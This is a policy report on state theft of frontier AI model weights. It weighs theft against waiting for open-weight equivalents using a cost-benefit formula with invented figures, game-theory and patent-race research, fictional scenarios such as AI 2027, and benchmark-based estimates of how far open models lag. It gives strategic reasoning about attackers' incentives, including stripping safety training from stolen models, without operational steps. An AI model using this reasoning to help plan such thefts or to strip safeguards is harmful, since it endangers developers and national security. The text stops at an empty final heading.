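# Model weight theft and the shrinking lead of frontier AI developers

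## Model weights, the lead of frontier developers and the question of theft

Model weight theft is the copying of a trained AI model's weights without its developer's consent. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer. The main worry is that states will steal frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, because states are the most able to steal them and have the most military use for them.

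Stealing a model takes effort and carries risk. Because rivals and freely downloadable models have followed the frontier closely, a state might not bother to steal a model if it will have an equal one within months anyway. Whether this reasoning holds depends on the length of the wait, the model the thief can reach, and the state involved.

### What a copied file contains

A large AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The weights store what the model has learned. Running the finished model is called inference, and the chips and power this takes are its inference compute.

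RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why the weights file is valuable to a thief. Reproducing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have taken the training data, the methods and a reported $78 million of training. A thief with the file needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network, and inference compute. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the file itself. RAND estimated the inference compute at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The fixed cost can still be high, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

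The weights file does not include the training data, the training code or most of what the developer's staff know. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that when companies give models away, users who have only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch. A thief who has only the weights cannot do so either.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. Stolen weights give the thief a capability they can use at once, while stolen know-how lets them build successive generations of models, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The paper uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would not have gained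 a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

The two overlap a little. Someone who has the weights can infer some of the techniques behind them, and can fine-tune the model, training it further on new data to specialise it or to remove its refusals. But the thief has only the model as it was when stolen, while the developer goes on to build the next one.

### Closed, open-weight and unreleased models

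An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The developer cannot undo the release, because copies spread beyond its control. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and any outside users access the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

Some closed models have no outside users yet. These unreleased models matter a good deal here because published comparisons mostly cover released ones. A developer's unreleased lead is the gap between its best internal model and its best released model. An internal model may also be released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged work such as AI research, even when customers can use it too. Some models are only partly released. Webster recounts that Anthropic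 first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, and later made a less capable version for the public.

Frontier developers' lead in unreleased models could grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are the opinions of a small group. One of them suggested that a company might hold back its strongest model and sell cheaper models derived from it, partly because releasing the strongest model would let rivals train on its answers.

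### Five routes to a capability

A state that wants what a frontier model can do has several ways to get it.

| Route | What the state ends up with | What the route depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model | Its own model, and the skill to make the next | Training chips, data, researchers and time |
| Download an open-weight model | A complete working copy of whatever others have released | Inference compute, and a developer somewhere that keeps releasing |
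| Distil a closed model | A new model that imitates the stronger one | Access to the stronger model's answers, and chips to train on them |
| Steal weights | A complete working copy of a closed or unreleased model | A successful theft, and inference compute |
| Buy access | Answers, but no model | A seller who keeps selling, and who may be watching |

Distillation, the least familiar of these, means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models; the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning ability of its large R1 model to smaller ones. Distilling somebody else's model copies abilities from it without access to its weights. Distillation requires querying the teacher, so an outsider cannot distil a model that its developer keeps wholly inside the company.

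A state can also combine these routes by downloading one model, training it on the answers of another and buying access to a third for work that is not secret. Stolen know-how falls under the route of building a model, because it makes building faster or cheaper.

### Lag and waiting time

The usual measure of how far a follower trails the leader is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag as *D − T*, where *D* is the date the follower's model came out and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. The leader has usually advanced further by date *D*, so a follower that has just "caught up" has only matched an older model.

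For a state considering theft, the more useful number is how many months it would take to get an equal model without stealing weights, whether by developing one itself, downloading one or using distillation. Buying access to a model does not count, because the buyer never holds the model.

An invented example shows how the lag between releases can differ from the time a thief gains. A company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it as a paid service in April. In October a foreign laboratory publishes an open-weight model that is just as good, so the lag between releases is six months. A state with no serious developers of its own and no means of distilling would gain nine months by stealing the weights in January, six in April and one in September. A second state has a domestic laboratory that will reach the same level in August without announcing it, so stealing the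 weights in April would gain that state four months. If either state needs two months to get the copy running, its gain shrinks by two months.

So the same lag can correspond to several waiting times, depending on who steals and when. A lag is measured after the follower has caught up, but a waiting time is a forecast that the state has to act on before knowing whether it is right.

### Why the wait differs from state to state

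China has strong developers of its own, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Without stealing a frontier model's weights, it would have to wait at most as long as these companies need to match the model. That wait does not depend on a foreign firm publishing its weights.

Russia, by contrast, is not competing at the frontier, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Russian developers adapt open-weight models for government and military use, drawing on Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russian companies also build on open weights. T-Bank, which built its models on Qwen, says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The developers of the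 Alice AI model, quoted in IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, say that starting from Qwen's weights cut training time by an order of magnitude. These companies took the weights legally, but their experience shows that a thief would gain both a working model and a head start on training a different one.

Usage figures also show this dependence. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek together handled about a third of all text processed on Yandex's cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Russia's waiting time is therefore mostly the time until somebody else releases an equal model. The same is probably true of Iran and North Korea, though much less is public about what either has built.

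The developers who release open models are now usually Chinese, and they may not always be willing to do so. Webster notes that Beijing could stop the releases, and that companies can hold models back for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with the strongest of its Qwen 3.6 models before returning to open release with Qwen 3.8. In July 2026 the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October it proposed export controls that cover large language models but exempt use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Days later a state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Open releases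 therefore continue, but developers must first register them with the government.

If Beijing did close that route, China's own waiting time would not change, but Russia's would probably lengthen. Russia would then have more reason to steal, and Chinese companies would be targets along with American ones. In their July talks, Chinese officials and companies also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

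### The question

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones range from a few months, according to the research group Epoch AI, to under a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. If these estimates are right, a stolen model soon loses its advantage because anyone can download a comparable one within months, and theft should be worth less. Does a state gain less from stealing a leading model when others catch up this fast?

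Some specialists describe the stakes in quite different units. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". A lead of a few months cannot by itself be worth years, so a claim of this size has to rest on something beyond the head start of one released model. There are several candidates, along with other reasons why a short lag might not make theft pointless:

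- The thief may take an unreleased model; The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, calls this the real risk to American interests.
- The same article argues that a stolen model could speed up the thief's own AI research, in which case the gain would outlast the model.
- A few months may be plenty for an urgent purpose, such as finding holes in an enemy's software before anyone repairs them.
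- A thief who keeps a way into the company can come back for the next model.
- Theft may cost a state so little, compared with training, that even a brief advantage pays for it.
- A state that waits is betting that others will go on releasing.
- Two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful in real work.
- A copy of the model that a rival's companies and agencies rely on lets the thief look for its weak points in private.

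No single kind of evidence settles whether other developers are catching up with the leaders. Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can show when a follower's released model matched a leader's, but developers may have trained on the questions or on very similar ones. Governments run their own tests, and some independent testers use held-out tests, whose questions they keep private. Both are a better check on whether the gap has really narrowed, especially in areas that matter to a state, such as hacking.

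Developers' disclosures are almost the only evidence about unreleased models, and Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers still cannot see enough to measure the risks. Technical experiments and cost figures help show whether a particular state could distil a model, or run a stolen one at useful scale. The conduct of states and companies shows which routes they choose, but this record is lopsided because a successful theft may never become known. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts of earlier technologies happened long enough ago for historians to see how much time the thief saved, which the AI record is too short to show. These cases also show how much the result depended on absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation a thief needs to turn stolen technology into something useful.

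## The theory of when stealing beats waiting or building

A state that steals a model accepts cost and risk now to get it earlier. The formula below shows what that trade-off depends on. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Net value of theft = *q* × [*v* × *u* × max(0, *L* − *d*) + *A*] − *C*

- *L* is the state's waiting time without theft, in months.
- *d* is the delay, in months, between the theft and the first real use of the copy.
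- *v* is the value of having the model one month early, for a state with all the chips it could use.
- *u* is the share of that value that the state's actual chips let it realise, from 0 to 1.
- *A* is any benefit that does not shrink as *L* shrinks, such as development spending saved or a lasting gain in research.
- *q* is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- *C* is the cost of the attempt, including the retaliation the state expects.

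If an equal model arrives before the thief has the copy running, the thief gains no time, and the "max" term sets that part of the value to zero.

In an invented example, a state can attempt a theft that costs $150 million and has an even chance of success. Each month of head start is worth $200 million, but the state has only enough chips to realise half of that. It needs two months to get the stolen copy running, and the theft brings no lasting benefits. If the state would otherwise wait eight months for an equivalent model, a successful theft gives it six useful months, worth $600 million in total. Because the theft succeeds only half the time, the average gain is $300 million, or $150 million after the cost. If the wait is only four months, a successful theft gives two useful months, and the state loses $50 million on average. It breaks even at a wait of five months.

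| Case | *L* (months) | *v* ($m) | *A* ($m) | Net value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long wait | 8 | 200 | 0 | +150 |
| Break-even | 5 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Short wait | 4 | 200 | 0 | −50 |
| Short wait, with a lasting benefit | 4 | 200 | 200 | +50 |
| Short wait, with more valuable months | 4 | 600 | 0 | +150 |

In the last two rows, the theft becomes worthwhile again even though the wait is still four months. One row adds a lasting benefit of $200 million. The other raises the value of a month to $600 million, which makes the theft exactly as attractive as it was at eight months.

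The break-even wait is *d* + (*C*/*q* − *A*)/(*v* × *u*). Once *A* reaches *C*/*q*, which is $300 million here, theft pays however short the wait is. Below that level, each month that rivals take off the wait lowers the value of theft by *q* × *v* × *u*, or $50 million, until the wait equals the delay. So a shorter gap weakens the incentive if nothing else changes. Disagreements about theft are mostly about whether the other terms stay the same and how large *A* is.

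### The argument that a short gap makes theft hardly worthwhile

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists the reasons an attacker might want a frontier model and considers how good each one is. He says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is more useful as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much financial value, although other countries might pay $100 million or more for them. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, he writes, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". The same reasoning applies to a state that keeps the model for itself. The model's value to that state depends on how much better it is than the one the state could download, and for how long.

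Banerjee thinks some of the other gains are small. A state like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. It would also learn little from the weights about building the next model, though a model trained on the company's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when prompted. A reader of the post doubted that current models contain information about how they were made, but thought a thief might work out some of the training data from the weights.

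A thief could also remove a stolen model's safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. But anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, so the thief again gains only time, unless the stolen model can do something that no open model can.

To get from these points to the conclusion that a short gap removes most of the reason to steal, one has to assume several things that Banerjee does not defend, and some that he questions himself:

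- A month of head start is worth about the same whether the gap is long or short.
- Theft costs as much, and is as likely to succeed, when the gap is short.
- The benefit ends when an equal model becomes available.
- The thief gets one model, which then ages.
- The state can actually get the equal model, and has no special reason to want the stolen one.

Each of these can fail.

### What a month of head start is worth

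As models improve, having one early may matter more. A month's lead could be a military advantage if the model finds serious holes in software, but is only a convenience if it drafts reports. In the example above, theft pays at a wait of eight months only if each month gained is worth more than $100 million. At a wait of four months, the threshold rises to $300 million because, after the two-month delay, theft gains only two months instead of six.

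A model by two economists happens to show both effects at once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two AI firms that choose how fast to develop when going too fast risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They do not model theft, but their profit function can be used to price one. A firm with capability *K* whose rival has capability *R* earns exp(α*K* − β*R*), where α is larger than β. Now suppose a follower trails a leader of capability *K* by a gap *G*, and closes the whole gap by stealing the leader's model. Its profit rises by:

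exp((α − β)*K*) × (1 − exp(−α*G*))

The second factor shrinks as the gap shrinks, as Banerjee's argument requires, but the first factor grows as the technology advances. If the gap halves while general progress doubles the first factor, the thief gains at least as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh chose this profit function to keep the mathematics simple, so it shows how the value of a month could rise but doesn't prove that it does.

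Research on patent races also suggests that the incentive to steal can be strong when the gap is small. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models competitors whose progress depends partly on luck. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Intuitively, one more step hardly matters when one competitor is far ahead, but it can decide the race when they are level. If AI development is like this, a stolen model could be worth most to a state that has nearly caught up.

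Laboratory tests support this only in part. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* found that the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way Harris and Vickers predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were a long way behind. Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory when they paired people at random in repeated races. Tied players made the most effort on average, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

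Even a well-confirmed theory of patent races would not apply directly to weight theft. A patent race has a finish line and a prize. If AI development has neither, a state that is two months behind gets today's model in two months. The theory is also about how hard competitors work, whereas theft can move the thief forward only as far as the gap allows. In the formula, a close race may raise *v*, but it also lowers *L* − *d*, so theft becomes more attractive only if *v* rises faster than *L* − *d* falls.

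There is little formal work on spying within such races. In *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, Stupak modeled races in which competitors can spy on each other. He found that espionage has no consistent effect on competitors' total investment or expected earnings, and that it can even improve the final product. So a state that steals will not necessarily build less. Kassab and Xie's players invested more after a round in which they had benefited from spillovers, meaning knowledge leaked between competitors.

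The prospect of theft also reduces the value of a lead. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this about a race to build human-level AI. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's weights, winning brings less benefit and losing does less harm. Better security increases both, which gives states more reason to race. A state that steals a model faces the same problem, since a third state could steal it in turn.

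### When a short gap makes theft cheaper

The chance of success and the cost of an attempt depend partly on how hard companies try to protect their weights, and companies have less reason to try when close substitutes are free. Because DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the frontier, Dean (2025) predicted in *Security Forecast* that security at American companies would be "less of a priority through 2025" and that they would keep giving many employees access to the weights.

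This works against Banerjee's argument. In the example with a four-month wait, theft loses $50 million if the attempt costs $150 million, but gains $50 million if weaker defences cut the cost to $50 million. A short gap can therefore reduce the value of stealing a model while also making the theft easier.

Retaliation is also part of *C*, but it does not necessarily shrink with the gap, because a government may punish the break-in itself, whatever the stolen model is worth. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a model it had stolen, partly because of the diplomatic consequences. Publishing would also give the developer a chance to recognise its own work.

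### Gains that outlast the gap

Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, if that model speeds up AI research. His example is a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could use it in its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. He thinks an unreleased model that doesn't provide such a speed-up may be less valuable to steal.

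Suppose a stolen model multiplies the thief's research speed by *m*, and the thief gets it *L* − *d* months before it would otherwise have had an equal one. In that time the thief does *m* × (*L* − *d*) months of ordinary research, a gain of (*m* − 1) × (*L* − *d*) months. If the wait *L* is four months and the delay *d* is two, a model that makes research 50% faster gains the thief one month of progress, and one that makes research five times as fast gains it eight.

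The thief keeps this progress after an equal model becomes available, so it belongs in *A*. The amount still depends on the length of the wait, but the formula leaves this out for simplicity. A short wait severely limits the lasting gain if the model helps researchers modestly, but much less if it helps them a great deal. Dean adds that a lead in research speed can compound, because faster research produces a better model, which speeds up research again. He therefore expected a lead of about six months to matter more in 2026 than before.

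The arithmetic also assumes that the thief can use the speed-up. Researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run the model, so a state short of chips would get less than the full multiplier. Most of the evidence on the size of the multiplier for today's internal models comes from the developers.

Savings on development are a simpler candidate for *A*. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model, including compute, data and engineering, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In the worked example, saving $300 million would justify theft whatever the waiting time. But a state saves this money only if the theft replaces spending it had planned. It saves nothing if it had planned to download an open-weight model. If a state means to build the next model itself, it still needs its researchers and chips after the theft, and may avoid only one training run.

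### One theft or continuing access

Because a stolen copy ages, a single theft gives an advantage that runs out, and the shorter the gap, the sooner it does.

A thief who can keep copying new models gains more than one who steals once. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, the wait for an equal one is four months, and the thief needs two months to get each copy running. Each copy then gives the thief two months with a model it would otherwise still be waiting for. Over a year that comes to eight months, worth $800 million at the earlier figures, against $200 million for one theft. If the chance of getting and keeping access for the year is still a half, the state would break even at a spend of $400 million. But a thief who stays longer is more likely to be caught, so the chance would probably be lower. And if open models followed within two months, even continuing access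 would gain no time.

Whether such access is realistic is disputed. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because companies would tighten security after a theft, but he would not be surprised if attackers had many. Know-how may be easier to take continuously than weights. Dean thinks know-how is much harder to protect, since around a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce important secrets from memory.

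If a state has only one chance to steal a model, it also has to decide when to use it. Suppose the model it could steal today is worth $300 million to it, the next one will be worth $900 million, and an attempt costs the same either way. If an attempt today has a one-in-two chance of success, waiting is better as long as a later attempt has more than a one-in-six chance. The state might therefore ignore a released model that open ones will soon match, and save its attempt for a more valuable one. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft so far would then be weak evidence of what states will do later.

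### States without developers of their own

States that depend on other people's releases usually wait longer, so *L* alone would give them more reason to steal. But they also tend to have fewer chips, and a long wait does little to make theft worthwhile if the thief cannot run the model at scale. With the other numbers unchanged, a state that would wait nine months but can realise only a tenth of the model's value loses $80 million on average by stealing, compared with $50 million for a state that would wait four months and can realise half.

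The cost of theft may also differ. A heavily sanctioned state has less to lose from retaliation. If the attempt cost it only $50 million, the same theft would net it $20 million. But its chance of success may be lower if it has fewer skilled people to spare.

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy stolen weights, which seems too narrow. The assumption makes sense for buyers who want to speed up research, but a government with no AI developers could still want a finished model for hacking or surveillance, and it can't expect one soon from a domestic laboratory. It can download an open model, buy access to one, ask an ally for help, or avoid the risk of theft by buying a copy from a state that has already stolen one.

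### Theft in published scenarios

The best-known account of a weight theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario of how AI might surpass people, intended as a forecast. In it, "OpenBrain" stands for whichever American company is ahead, and "DeepCent" for the leading Chinese one.

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain's Agent-1 model speeds up its algorithmic research, the search for better training methods, by 50%. If China stole Agent-1, its research would speed up by nearly as much. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, "but perhaps only once", so China's leaders have to choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for something better. They wait until February 2027, when they steal Agent-2. That model can triple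 the pace of algorithmic research, and OpenBrain has kept it for internal use because of its dangers.

The theft brings retaliation and does not give China the lead. The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain tightens its security. By August 2027 DeepCent has Agent-2 running and has trained it further, but progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It is two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. Some Chinese officials want another theft, while others urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

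Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable project of its own.

The scenario assumes much of this, including the six-month gap and the success of the theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues did draw on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Dean's forecast gives reasons for the timing of the theft. But the gain of nearly 50% from stealing Agent-1 follows from how useful the scenario assumes Agent-1 to be. The fall in the gap from six months to two also can't be attributed to the theft alone, because China pools its chips and researchers and keeps stealing secrets in the same period.

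The scenario helps explain how a lead of months could be worth years. OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at ten times the ordinary pace in June 2027 and 25 times in August. At those rates, two months of research would produce 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If AI research ever speeds up this much, the warning in *AI Security Priorities* that a theft could erase years of advantage would be plausible even with rivals close behind.

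In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, though they still thought 2027 a serious possibility. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published the scenario, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The revision concerns the speed of AI progress, not the theft, but most of the theft's value in the scenario comes from automated research. If that research arrives later, the strongest reason to steal does too.

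In AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2. China's DeepCent is more than six months behind, which the story calls "a lifetime in the AI world". Three American companies are close together at the frontier, with OpenBrain only about a month ahead of the others in AI research. Their competition does not protect any of them from theft in this story, because China trails them all.

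Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give a different reason for a state to steal. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first country to build it might keep its advantage for years, and they argue that rivals would sabotage its project rather than let that happen. They include weight theft in a series of hostile acts that escalates towards open attack. They think it implausible that any company could keep its weights safe from a superpower, and they consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than public release.

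On this view, a state steals to avoid being dominated, and even a brief gap could be intolerable. Suppose a state believes that each month without a comparable model carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $1 trillion loss, which having the model would remove. Getting the model a month sooner is then worth $1 billion to the state. With a four-month wait and the other numbers from the worked example, theft would gain it $350 million on average. This result depends almost entirely on the state's belief about the risk and the size of the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that states will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but do not derive this from such a calculation.

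Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* responds to the argument that states fearing a rival's superintelligence would launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply. The paper breaks this argument into three claims and examines the grounds for each. Sabotage gives a worried state an alternative to theft, since the state can slow the leader down instead of catching up. It also doesn't require the chips needed to run a stolen model, so a state with a low *u* might prefer it.

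Theft is also common when people act out an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Dean asked attendees at AI security workshops to say anonymously whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and reports a strong consensus that one would. Neither finding is strong evidence about real states, because players do not suffer real retaliation and people who attend AI security workshops are likely to be worried about theft already.

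Estimates of the American lead vary a good deal, and policy could change the lead itself. The Cipher Brief's article cites experts who put China seven to ten months behind. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues in its 2028 scenarios that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and distilling American models. Such a lead would also make American weights more attractive to steal, because the same measures would close off cheaper ways of catching up. In the worked example, a 12-month wait raises the net value of theft to $350 million.

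But export controls would also make theft less valuable, because China would have fewer chips to run what it stole. If they cut the share of a stolen model's value that China could use from a half to a tenth, theft would lose $50 million on average with a 12-month wait but gain $70 million with a 24-month wait.

All these calculations require the state to know how long it would have to wait, which is harder to tell when developers keep their best models private. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms whose internal progress stays hidden until deployment. The longer it stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. A state that had no spies inside the company and judged by released models alone would underestimate the wait, and might see less reason to steal than it had.

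## How far followers trail on public benchmarks

Most of the evidence that rivals are only months behind comes from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems such as exam questions or programming tasks. On these benchmarks, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about one to ten months, depending on the tests used and how the gap is measured.

### From scores to months

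The lag in months is the time between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the two on a single date. In this invented example, the follower matches each of the leader's scores exactly four months later.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 102 | 100 | 2 | 4 months |
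| 8 | 106 | 102 | 4 | 4 months |
| 12 | 114 | 106 | 8 | 4 months |

The lag stays the same, but the score gap quadruples because the leader is speeding up. Something similar has happened with real models since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. A four-month lag therefore means a gap of almost 5 points at the newer pace and 2 at the older one. The score gap is a better measure than the lag of how much capability a state gives up if it waits rather than steals a model.

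Developers release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leaders' models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5, so its measured lag depends on which model it is compared with. Some analysts avoid this choice by fitting a smooth curve to each side's scores, but this hides sudden jumps.

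### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to 100%. Following progress over several years therefore means linking old, easy tests to new, hard ones. Item response theory, which test designers developed for comparing people who sat different exams, does this with one number for each test-taker and one for each task:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

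Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is 2 units higher, and 12% of the time when it is 2 units lower.

Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. The hard test must then be 2 units more difficult. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 12%, so its ability is 2 units below that test's difficulty, which equals the difficulty of the easy test. Under the theory, B would score 50% on the easy test.

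The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and each benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and that score can change as Epoch adds data on other models.

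The method assumes that a single number describes a model well enough. A model that is excellent at programming but weak at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither skill accurately.

### Open and closed models on Epoch's index

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. An earlier estimate of roughly a year, current in 2024, is now out of date.

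Epoch AI's next estimate, published on 29 May 2026, covered that year up to 28 May. It put the lag at four months and the score gap at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To test for significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

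The six-month figure fits the score gap better, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A state that wants to be sure its model is as good as the one it could steal should plan on a lag closer to six months than four.

The points also translate roughly into the length of task a model can do. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If the relation still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

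### Why the Chinese lag comes out longer

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months and reached 14 months before a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in May 2024.

This seems at odds with the three-month figure for open models over almost the same period, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Part of the difference comes from Meta, an American company that used to release some of the best open models. Its Llama 3.1-405B counted as level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, which brought the open-closed lag to zero for a while without reducing China's lag.

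The two estimates also use different counting rules. In the October data, Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Epoch treated them as equal because the difference was within statistical noise, but in its comparison of countries it required scores to be within one point. For that comparison it also averaged the Chinese lag over days, so long stretches without a new Chinese leader count heavily, whereas the October estimate averaged over capability levels.

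The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so China's lag and the open models' lag should be similar if measured the same way. The old seven-month average is therefore a poor guide to whether China is further behind than the open models that Russia can download.

### Other tests, other lags

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages a set of benchmarks with weights it chooses. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the best open models were 6 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5. yaroslavvb converted the firm's scores into months of lag, which ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. On 17 June the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months but was still 9 points behind the new leader, Anthropic's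 Claude Fable 5.

The choice of benchmarks can double the measured lag. In results announced on 28 May, Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, measuring the lag at a series of score thresholds on each. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Some of the extra lag on private tests may come from how the models are hosted. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. But the extra lag also suggests that developers of open models tune them to the public tests.

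Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the gap should be measured era by era rather than with a single trend line. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long jobs with software tools. They scored the main models of each era on benchmarks from that era. Each time, a closed developer took the lead with a new kind of model, and the others then worked out how to copy it. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the agent era. In each era, they caught up in about half the time it had taken in the one before.

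Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which closed model the catch-up time is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. If the cycle is real, though, a state relying on open models would wait longest just after a closed developer has found something new, which is probably also when a stolen copy would be worth most.

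### How close Kimi K3 came

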